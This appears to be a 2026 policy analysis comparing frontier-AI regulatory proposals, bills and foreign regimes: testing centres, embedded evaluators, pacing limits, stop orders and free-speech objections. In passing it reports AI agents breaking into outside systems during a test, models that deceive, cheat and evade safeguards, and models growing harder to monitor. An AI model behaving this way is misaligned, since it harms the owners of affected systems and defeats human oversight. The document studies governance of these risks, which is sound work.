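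This is still more than the federal government has now. The review President Trump created by executive order on the same day is voluntary and concerns cyberattacks, while OpenAI's version would be compulsory and also cover biological, chemical and nuclear threats and loss of control over AI. Large developers would undergo a yearly outside audit. Assessors certified by the centre would periodically examine models that a company uses only internally, and measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. OpenAI also says the law should not give companies blanket protection from lawsuits over severe harms.

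The plan's reporting rule has a gap. OpenAI would have companies report critical safety incidents "involving deployed models". The break-in at Hugging Face a month later happened during a test and involved an unreleased prototype, so a company could argue that it did not have to report a similar event.

There is a reasonable case for an evaluator without a veto. A single government office would not decide which software people may use, and it would find it harder to do political favours. Publishing a bad result could be enough to change a company's mind, since customers and lawyers would read it.

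Fatima Faisal Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, finds this arrangement workable for most risks but weak for the worst ones. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary that shares the blueprint's title, Khan (2026) argues that the compulsory evaluation is close to advice, because disclosing an evaluator's warning does not prevent the release.

The deadline makes this worse, because the rule would be least effective when the centre was busiest. If the centre could evaluate four models in a quarter and developers submitted six, two could go on sale without a finished evaluation. Khan suggests either funding the centre to match its workload or giving it a limited extension when it runs late. The extension seems an easy improvement, because a fixed limit would still protect developers from waiting indefinitely.

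Khan also worries about timing. OpenAI wants federal law to override state laws on the same risks. Congress could do that in a day, but developing the tests and finding enough qualified auditors would take years. There is no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement. Even defining a reportable incident may take a long time. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure in 2022, and four years later officials had not settled which incidents count. If the states lost their laws in the meantime, developers would face fewer rules than before. Anthropic opposes overriding state law unless the federal replacement is at least as strong as its own framework.

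OpenAI's preference for private assessors is also open to question. Governments usually certify private inspectors when there is too much work for officials to do themselves. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers, few enough for the government to assess directly. That would avoid the conflict of interest that arises when a company pays its own examiner.

### Hassabis's standards body and Altman's forum

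In July, Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, proposed a third design: an AI standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of the federal Securities and Exchange Commission. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he argues that the body would need a lot of money to hire leading experts and run large tests, and that the industry should provide most of it. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

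The body would decide which models count as frontier models by their scores on a set of benchmarks, or standard tests, which it would review regularly as models improved. Scores measure ability more directly than computing power does, and they would still identify strong models if developers learned to train them with less computing power. However, scores are available only after training. The rules would cover frontier models from any country, including those that anyone can download, and would exempt models that score below the threshold.

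At first, companies would voluntarily share a frontier model for up to 30 days before release. The body would test it for cyber and biological dangers, and for signs of deception or attempts to get round its safeguards. It would work with federal agencies and national laboratories on matters of national security. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. If the situation became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

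Hassabis expects the companies to help write the first tests, because they have most of the expertise. Later the body would develop its own tests and keep them secret. Otherwise developers could train their models to do well on the known questions, and a good score would be a poor guide to how a model behaves elsewhere. He suggests updating the tests about every three months at first, far more often than government agencies usually change their rules.

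Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the proposal "excellent", and other rivals, including Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also praised it, according to Axios. The plan was easy to praise because its first stage would be voluntary. FINRA's authority depends on a law that requires most stockbrokers who deal with the public to join it. Hassabis's body would need a similar law before it could keep a model off the market, and he does not explain who would decide when the voluntary stage should end.

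Altman had meanwhile returned to the international idea, proposing in the Financial Times a US-led forum that would set standards, analyse risks and share AI technology with countries and companies that follow the rules. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, recounts the proposal in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) and presents a federal law as the foundation for it. Axios compares the forum to the International Atomic Energy Agency, with access to models and markets as the reward for compliance. That reward could influence a government that needs American models. It would have less influence over a leading developer, which already has the technology, unless the company also lost customers for breaking the rules.

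Amodei, Altman and Hassabis have all accepted outside testing, but they have not converged on giving outside bodies the power to limit access to dangerous models. Axios concluded that they had, as part of a rough shared framework, but OpenAI's June blueprint explicitly denies its evaluator any power over release.

### The September call for a slower pace

The June and July plans mostly call for checks on models shortly before public release and do little about how fast companies develop them. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the pace of development also had to change, because AI was speeding up AI research and capabilities were advancing faster than safety work. He also cited the Hugging Face break-in, fearing that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions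 of dollars in damage.

He proposed three steps. Each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators roughly the access that its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Anthropic immediately committed to having embedded evaluators. An ordinary tester sees how a finished model responds, but an embedded evaluator could also watch how the company trains it, compare what staff do with what the company has promised, and report incidents. Amodei points to banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. The comparison is helpful, but bank supervisors have legal authority to back their objections, while Anthropic's evaluators are there at the company's invitation.

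The other steps need governments. Some kinds of agreement between competitors are legally difficult, and Amodei says they would require government support. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also wanted companies to set voluntary standards while legislators worked on laws, which take time. To keep China from overtaking during a slowdown, he would restrict its access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment and protect American models better against theft.

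Musk and others signed an open letter in 2023 asking all laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful models for at least six months. Amodei and Altman did not sign. Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can now study those problems directly. He thinks an extra year or two to do so could greatly reduce the risk.

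Altman agreed with Amodei within hours and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk also backed the call, and Hassabis thought the direction was right but the details were unfinished, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the companies' voluntary safety policies might have to become widely mandated standards. He favoured both continuing development with better safeguards and coordinating a slowdown where necessary, Kumari reports in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*.

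Altman went further at the United Nations Security Council that month. He said developers should not train an AI system unless they could make a strong case that it would remain under human control, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. Such a law would apply before a model existed and would be far stricter than the June blueprint, which leaves the decision to the developer even after a bad test.

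The companies' subsequent actions were mixed. OpenAI temporarily paused training of its most capable models in September. The Tribune also cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing advanced models after calling for a slower pace. In Zvi Mowshowitz's view, given in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, companies have only partly kept the promise of employee-like access. They have given evaluators some access but withheld some things, partly to protect their intellectual property. If the law guaranteed access, evaluators would not have to negotiate for it.

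### The proposals of 30 November

By the end of November, Amodei was asking for legislation in almost every area that the September essay had left to voluntary action. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he wrote, as quoted by VandeHei and Allen. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) sets out five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of frontier AI development.

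Under these principles, a developer would assess a new frontier model when training began and again when staff started to use it, well before any public release. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would also test it. If the risk to the public was unacceptable, the government could follow a defined procedure to block training, internal use or release. In June, Amodei had asked only for a power over deployment. The new power would also cover the kind of testing in which models broke into outside systems in 2026.

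Under the proposed speed limit, a company that finished a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models, and a qualified agency could make the wait much longer. Because the restriction covers only that use, the company could in principle sell the model to customers in the meantime. Outsiders cannot see which model a company's engineers are using, but evaluators embedded in the company could check.

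A 90-day wait would delay progress by much less than 90 days, because researchers would still have the previous model. If the previous model lets them do 1.5 days' worth of unaided research in a day, and the new one lets them do 2, they would complete 135 days' worth during the wait instead of 180. With the new model, they could make up the missing 45 in about 23 days. The delay would be larger if the new model were a much bigger improvement.

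In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026), a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, estimated the effect with a more detailed model of AI progress. He assumed that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which is generous to the proposal. The table below shows his median estimates, which he says are very uncertain. The last two rows are voluntary measures that Anthropic announced for itself.

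| Measure | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Anthropic's trial wait of 14 days, if kept up | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| Anthropic's one-time, six-week delay in pre-training its next models | 2 to 3 days | 2 to 3 days |

For the six-week delay, Lifland gives a single figure for the arrival of dangerous capabilities and thinks it is slightly too low. The delay is short because the company's other research continued. On these estimates, the proposals would give some extra time, but far less than the year or two Amodei hoped for in September.

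Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research. He also believes that making the risk very small would take many years, longer than the American lead over China, so he wants an early pause and a serious attempt at an international agreement. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he believes that companies can build it safely. They disagree mostly about how long the safety research will take. National rules might provide a useful part of that time if a year or two is enough, but they clearly cannot if it takes ten.

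Amodei also wants states to remain free in most areas to go further than federal law, and companies to remain liable for harm even when they follow the rules. Mowshowitz agrees with both points but asks how the assessments would be enforced. A company could write a report that meets the legal requirements but reveals very little. Mowshowitz says Anthropic itself wrote one safety framework to comply with Californian law and keeps another as its real policy. An embedded evaluator might notice when a company's practice differs from its report, which is a good reason to combine the two requirements.

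Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a much shorter proposal on the same day. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. They worry that even a perfectly well-behaved system might be beyond human control if people could no longer understand it. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. To pass each capability threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough.

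They suggest measuring capability mainly by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities p1, p2 and so on up to pN to the N words that actually come next in a text, its perplexity is:

(p1 × p2 × … × pN)^(−1/N)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words. If it gives each correct word a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2. A lower perplexity means better predictions, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

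A perplexity score depends on which text the model predicts and how the software divides that text, so two companies can get different results from equally good models. It also does not capture improvements from letting a model reason through a problem in steps. Pachocki accepts both limitations, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report. OpenAI has published its own scores over time, but it calculated them with internal software, and outsiders cannot verify them. A legal threshold would need a common text and an independent body to run the test. OpenAI says other evaluations should accompany perplexity.

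The safeguards needed to pass the first threshold would concern monitorability, meaning how well people can see what a model is doing and why. OpenAI chose monitorability because its models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. So far, the proposal describes what a regulator might measure but does not propose a regulator. InfoCom observes that it leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would have. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a great deal.

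VandeHei and Allen report that Hassabis endorsed Prime Minister Andy Burnham's call for a global agreement on human control, and that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, said there was "no path forward without regulation".

### The plans side by side

The table sets out the main proposals since 2017. A dash means that the point is not a main feature of the plan.

| Proposal | Body | Trigger | Power | Funding | Legal force |
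|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, July 2017 | Public regulator | – | Study the field, then write rules | – | Binding |
| Altman, May 2023 | New US agency | Capability above a set scale | Grant and withdraw licences | – | Binding |
| OpenAI, May 2023 | International authority | Capability, or resources such as computing power | Inspect, audit, restrict deployment | – | Voluntary at first, binding later |
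| Microsoft, May 2023 | New US agency | Highly capable models and their data centres | License developers and data centres | – | Binding |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | Commerce Department testing centre | Most capable models, before release | Test and recommend changes; no veto | Federal budget | Testing binding, advice not |
| Amodei, June 2026 | Federal agency, or private testers under government supervision | 10^25 operations, plus a revenue or spending test | Block, reverse or penalise release | – | Binding |
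| Altman, mid-2026 | US-led international forum | Taking part in the forum | Set standards, offer access to technology | – | Condition of access |
| Hassabis, July 2026 | Industry body under federal supervision | Benchmark scores | Review for up to 30 days; later, keep failing models off the US market | Mostly industry | Voluntary at first, binding later |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Outside evaluators inside each company | Being a frontier developer | Check practices, report incidents | – | Voluntary, with a call for governments to require it |
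| Amodei, November 2026 | Government agency, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | New frontier model, from the start of training | Block training, internal use or release; impose a waiting period | – | Binding |
| Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | None named | Capability thresholds, measured partly by perplexity | Hold back progress until safeguards are adequate | – | Left open |

### A failed biology test, a week before release

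In a hypothetical case, a large American developer plans to release a model in seven days. An outside tester finds that, even with its safeguards on, the model gives practical help with making a dangerous virus. The company replies that the answers contain little that a biology student could not find in a library. A rival has just released a strong model, and the company does not want to wait.

Under current rules, the company could go ahead if it published the report that state law requires, unless the Commerce Department again improvised with export controls.

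Under OpenAI's June plan, a company could release a model once the federal centre had finished evaluating it or missed the deadline. The company would have to publish the finding and explain its response. Few companies would want to announce that their model helps people make viruses, and the document would be valuable evidence in a later lawsuit. However, a would-be attacker could also learn from it which model to use. The centre might persuade the company to delay the release, but nobody would have the power to require it.

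Under Hassabis's plan, testing would be voluntary at first, so a company could ignore the result or never submit its model. Once the tests became compulsory, the model could not go on sale in the United States until it passed. The company might still offer it abroad, where someone could use it to make a virus that would spread to other countries.

Amodei's June plan was made for a case like this. It lists biology as one of four dangers and would let the government block the release. Officials would still have to decide within a week, by a fair procedure, whether the risk was unacceptable. If they took longer, the company might release the model and have to withdraw it later. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, as Anthropic showed when it cut off access in June, but not one that people have already downloaded. A law based on this plan should therefore bar companies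 from releasing a model that fails a test until officials have reviewed the result.

The agency Altman described in 2023 could make a powerful threat to revoke the company's licence, but officials might hesitate to shut down a whole company over one disputed test. His November proposal with Brockman might not catch the model at all, because the criteria at its first threshold would focus on whether people can monitor the model, and a model that is easy to monitor can still contain the knowledge needed to make a virus.

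Amodei's November plan would probably expose the problem sooner. The company would have assessed the model before its own staff used it, and embedded evaluators might have seen the results months before the planned release. The company would then have time to fix the safeguards and test them again. It could also block the dangerous answers for the general public and give a fuller version to vetted laboratories.

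Someone would still have to decide whether the company was right about the library. Knowledge that helps with a virus also helps with designing drugs, so a model can fail a test because it is good at ordinary biology. Lifland sees no way to avoid such disputes while the science of risk assessment is so immature. He expects many problems with letting the government settle them, but prefers that to trusting a company to weigh the public's safety against its own release date.

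## Powers a regulator could hold: disclosure, audit, approval and stop orders

The outcome of a dispute like the one over the virus test depends on what the law lets officials do. The main American bills of 2026 combine the mildest powers, which require developers to report on their models and allow outside audits, with the most drastic, which lets the government halt a model in an emergency. Developers would not need approval for an ordinary release.

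### Six powers in rising order

| Power | What it means | What it can prevent | Main cost | What the regulator must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required disclosure | Developers must publish or report certain facts | Concealment, and repeats of the same accident elsewhere | Staff time, some loss of secrecy | Which facts to ask for |
| Independent audit | Outsiders check a developer's records, systems or models | Empty or false safety promises | Fees, exposure of trade secrets | Whether the auditor is competent |
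| Corrective order | Officials tell a developer to fix a particular fault | Harm from a fault that someone has found | The repair itself | The fault and a remedy that works |
| Licensing of developers | A company needs permission to operate | Work by reckless or incompetent companies | Fewer new competitors | Whether the company is fit to do the work |
| Pre-market approval | Each product needs permission before release | Release of a dangerous product | Delay for safe products too | Enough to judge a product before the public uses it |
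| Stop order | Officials suspend a model's training, use or sale | Harm that is under way or close | Sudden loss of a service people rely on | That the danger is real, within days or hours |

Disclosure is the easiest of these powers for legislators to pass. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of state bills with foreign rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that modest bills close to existing industry practice became law while the strictest ones failed. Publishing a safety plan is a small burden for a large developer. But publication prevents harm only if somebody acts on it, and potential victims, such as the owner of a server that a model is about to break into, probably won't have read the plan. Confidential incident reports can do more, because officials can use them to warn other companies about the same fault.

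An audit gives officials a reason to believe what a company has published. Illinois was the first state to require yearly independent audits of frontier models, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028 (Tam, *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*). An auditor can check fairly easily whether a company ran the tests it promised. Judging whether those tests were good enough is much harder and requires a standard.

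Officials could use a corrective order to make a company isolate its test computers without restricting the rest of its business. This costs less than a ban, but if officials order the wrong fix, the company pays for it and the danger remains.

Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic congresswoman from Washington state, combined licensing with approval in a legislative framework she released in October 2026. Under her plan, an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve its charter, and smaller ones would apply to a new federal authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Charters would need renewal every ten years, and high-risk systems would also need federal approval before release. A charter requirement could keep out a company with a record of recklessness, but it would give officials little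 information about a model the company builds years later. Requiring approval before release would let officials assess that model, but it would also delay safe ones. The framework does not define "AI company", so nobody can tell how many businesses would need a charter. Having Congress vote on each large company would also invite heavy lobbying.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, concerns only emergencies. Developers would have to keep the ability to slow down or shut off their most advanced systems, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The department would have to recognise a catastrophe in time to prevent it, which would be difficult unless someone had already been reporting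 on the model. Even a regulator that only issues stop orders therefore depends on milder powers such as disclosure.

### The FRONTIER Act's duties and verifiers

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, sets out this combination in detail. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is its co-author. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write the rules, receive the reports and license outside verifiers. Developers would be grouped into tiers by size, with each tier adding duties to those of the tier below.

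| Tier | Who belongs to it | Duties that begin at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; report risks from internal use, normally every three months |
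| Very large | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

A large developer's auditor would check whether the company had followed its own framework. A very large developer's verifier would also judge whether the framework and the safeguards were good enough.

To be "good enough" here, the safeguards must ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also result from the model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

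A model with expected benefits of $20 billion and a 1% chance of causing a $500 billion disaster has an expected loss of $5 billion, so it passes a test that only requires expected benefits to exceed expected losses. It passes even if the developer has skipped a $200 million precaution that would halve the expected loss, although in Shavell's model of accidents society would want the developer to pay for that precaution. A stricter test would require the developer to have taken every safeguard worth its cost.

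The FRONTIER Act calls its verifiers independent verification organisations. To get a licence, an organisation would submit a plan that sets out its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it will keep its methods up to date. It would also have to show that it is independent of the AI industry. It would lose the licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

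At least every six months, the verifier would report to the Under Secretary and the developer simultaneously, which would make it harder for the developer to get the findings softened. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done, or planned to do, about the recommendations, and the verifier would then have seven days to give its opinion on whether that was adequate. Within 30 days of the original report, the developer would send the outcome to the Under Secretary and publish the report with sensitive parts redacted. If later evidence overturned the verifier's conclusions, the verifier would have seven days to file a new report.

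This procedure does not clearly require the developer to follow the advice. The Under Secretary must write regulations on when correction becomes mandatory, but the bill does not specify their content. A power to issue ordinary corrective orders would fill this gap.

Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) defended private verifiers in June, when the plan was part of an earlier draft, arguing that they are more agile than a federal regulator. Americans for Responsible Innovation instead wants the government to do the checking at first and gradually hand it over to approved private firms, because no independent market for this work exists yet. That order seems more practical while there are so few frontier developers. Under the bill, the duty to hire a verifier starts no earlier than a year after the first licensed one has room for a client, so it would never start if no suitable organisation came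 forward.

Verifiers would also be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they had assessed. Victims could sue only over death or serious injury, and only if they could prove wilful misconduct. Immunity might persuade cautious firms to become verifiers, but their main incentive to work carefully would then be the threat of losing their licence.

*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that only one line in the bill's definitions establishes the office that would issue those licences. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write three sets of regulations. The bill provides no general budget for the office, and the fees it allows would cover only the cost of registration.

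*Congress moves at tech pace* also criticises the July bill for dropping the June draft's whistleblower protections. The bill lets any member of the public report an incident confidentially, but an employee who told the Under Secretary about an accident the company had hidden could still be fired for it.

### Penalties and emergency orders

A developer that breached its reporting or verification duties would face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day, so a single breach lasting a year could cost $365 million. That is more than a fifth of average annual revenue for a company at the bottom of the top tier, with $5 billion of revenue over three years, but about 0.7% for a company with annual revenue of $50 billion.

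Registration is the part of the FRONTIER Act that most resembles a licence, since a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without it. But a company just has to file a statement and pay a fee to register, and the bill gives the Under Secretary no grounds for turning down one that does both. The specific penalty for failing to register is only $10,000 a day.

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgement, that takes effect when the developer receives it. Officials would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too close to allow this.

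The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. The Secretary would then have 30 days to rule on the request. The order would lapse after 45 days, or seven days after the ruling if that came sooner. If a developer applied on day 10 and the ruling came on day 40, the Secretary would have five days left to issue a final order or let the first one lapse. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding based on current facts.

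An order would normally also cover modified versions of the model, and later models trained largely on its output, so that a developer couldn't make a small change and carry on under a new name. Anyone who violated an order would face a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and up to ten years in prison if the violation was wilful.

These orders would replace the improvised methods of June 2026. No federal official, including the president, could use another law to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still restrict a model for a different reason, which might include a jailbreak that helps ordinary hackers, so the bill would make the export-control episode harder to repeat but not impossible.

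### The November revisions and the SAFE AI Act

Trahan was reworking the bill in November and might advance it without Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). One change concerns the states, which the July text would bar from imposing new duties on developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind this provision targets. Critics had already called the June draft a "giveaway to the AI industry", partly because it blocked state laws, the Washington Examiner reported in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

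The revised version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement.

Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released the outline of a rival bill, the SAFE AI Act, on 19 November. It would require safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks, and would create civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). States could adopt stronger protections. The sponsors were still seeking expert advice on the legal text, so the powers could change before they introduce the bill.

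The choice of powers may depend on which ones can win enough votes in Congress. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats in January. Wiblin explains in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that a bill normally needs 60 senators to overcome a filibuster, and 67 senators and 290 representatives to override a veto. Four Republican senators could therefore be enough to pass a bill, but overriding a Trump veto would take eleven, along with 31 Republicans in the House. Wiblin sees signs that incident reporting, whistleblower protection and kill switches might attract majorities that large.

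### Bills that set conditions on release

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy. On request, they would have to hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which are needed to run it). Nobody could deploy such a model without complying. The fine would be at least $1 million a day, whereas in the FRONTIER Act that figure is the maximum.

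The developer must take part in the tests, but the bill does not require the model to pass them. If testers found that a model could help to build a weapon, the developer would receive a formal report of the risk and could still release the model. The programme is mainly a way for the government to gather evidence. The department would have to recommend permanent rules, which might include licensing, within 360 days, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Collecting evidence before designing an approval system is sensible, although a dangerous model could be released in the meantime.

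Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, proposed requiring companies to register frontier models and give the NSA their weights at least 21 days before release. Companies that failed to comply would pay at least $100,000 a day while the model remained available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). With the weights, the agency could test a model on its own computers without relying on the developer's staff, but anyone who broke into those computers could copy the whole model.

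Warner's bill would also set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board within NIST. The bill defines a frontier model as one that performs very well, or could after modification, at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health (Office of Sen. Warner, 2026).

In September 2026, senators blocked a separate bill that would have created an AI Safety Board with 45 days of access to models. In the previous U.S. Congress, a Senate bill for an AI Safety Review Office would have covered frontier models, advanced chips and rented computing power, but it did not become law either.

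The delay caused by a fixed access period depends on when the period starts. If the period is 45 days, a developer that hands over a finished model has to delay its release by 45 days. A developer that hands over a nearly finished version 30 days before its planned release has to delay by only 15. The testers would then have examined a different model from the one people use, so a law would have to state how much a developer may change the model without restarting the access period.

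### Two systems already in force

The European Union's AI Act does not require approval before a general-purpose model is released, but the AI Office, part of the European Commission, has strong powers after release. Every provider must publish a summary of its training data. Providers must also keep technical documentation, except for free and open-source models without "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them for serious dangers, reduce the risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents.

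The office can demand documents and run its own evaluations. The Commission can then ask a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although the Act calls this a request, a provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €50 billion in revenue, the maximum is €1.5 billion. A fine of $1 million a day for a single breach would take about four years to reach a similar amount.

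The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Act allowed the Commission to enforce them from 2 August 2026. The 2026 changes to the Act came from the Digital Omnibus, a Commission proposal of November 2025 that was mainly meant to give companies more time to meet the rules on high-risk uses such as recruitment. The proposal did not change the core powers over general-purpose models. It would have put the AI Office, rather than national authorities, in charge of many applications that a company builds on its own model.

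China checks some generative AI services before the public can use them. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Officials review the filing and can delay the launch, so in practice it works much like approval. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, so a regulator can evidently process hundreds of applications, at least when the tests are fairly standard.

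The tests are mostly about content. Under a technical standard from February 2024, developers test their models on one set of questions the model should refuse and another it should answer. A model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The second limit is a good idea that Western regulators could borrow, because it stops developers from passing with a model that refuses almost everything. But the questions to refuse include political ones, so the procedure enforces censorship as well as screening for dangerous instructions.

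### Whether a licence for a model restricts speech

An American approval system could also be used for censorship, which is one reason opponents invoke the First Amendment. They argue that a model consists of code and produces text and pictures, so a law against releasing it without permission is a prior restraint, meaning an official ban on speech before anyone has heard it. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraints.

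A federal appeals panel held in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999) that export licensing of encryption source code was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code.

The main reply to the free-speech objection is that code does things as well as expressing ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the order concerned what the program did, not any idea it expressed. That reasoning fits a rule that blocks a model for its ability to break into computers. It is harder to apply to biology, because a dangerous answer about a virus consists of words that someone reads and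 acts on. It is also unclear whether model weights count as speech, since nobody can read them as a programmer reads source code. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to hold that a chatbot's output is speech.

The Supreme Court ruled in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) that a film censor must act quickly, bear the burden of proof and get a prompt decision from a court. The FRONTIER Act would only partly meet these requirements. The Secretary would bear the burden of proof at the hearing but would also make the ruling. A developer could not challenge a provisional order in court on ordinary legal grounds until a final order followed, although it could still argue that the emergency power itself was unconstitutional.

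A bill that Anthropic drafted would avoid most of this problem by requiring the Commerce Department to go to a federal judge to halt a model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). This would protect the developer better, but the judge would have to understand difficult technical evidence very quickly.

Disclosure requirements can raise free-speech problems. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and misinformation. Courts are usually more willing to let the government demand plain facts about a product. A law that requires test results and incident dates is therefore more likely to survive a free-speech challenge than one that requires a company to state its opinions.

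The objection is a good reason to require approval only for a short list of dangerous abilities and to give developers quick access to a court. It is much weaker against rules on training, testing and internal use, where the company is not trying to say anything to the public.

### A model that never leaves the company

Suppose a company finishes a model on 1 April and decides not to sell it. Its engineers use the model to write code and help design a successor. The model is very good at attacking computers and has access to the company's network.

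China's measures do not apply to a model that a company uses only for internal work, because they exempt developers who offer no service to the public. European duties mostly apply to models placed on the market, so they will often not cover such a model either. Warner's 21-day period would not start, because it is tied to release.

The Hawley–Blumenthal ban would not apply either, because the U.S. Senate bill defines deployment as giving access to a model outside the developer's custody. The bill's testing duty would still apply, because a company would have to join the programme and hand over the weights on request once it had taken steps to begin training a large enough model. The Department of Energy might discover the danger, but the bill would give it no power to make the company stop using the model.

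The FRONTIER Act explicitly covers internal use, but officials could be slow to find out about the model. The registration statement lists the company's owners and contacts but not its models, so Commerce might first hear of this one in the quarterly summary of risks from internal use, perhaps as late as the end of June. The verifier could ask for records and question staff at any time, but it would only have to report every six months, unless its earlier conclusions no longer held or it found an imminent catastrophic risk. By the time officials found out, the company might already be training the model's successor. Trahan's planned rules on recursive self-improvement are meant to address this situation.

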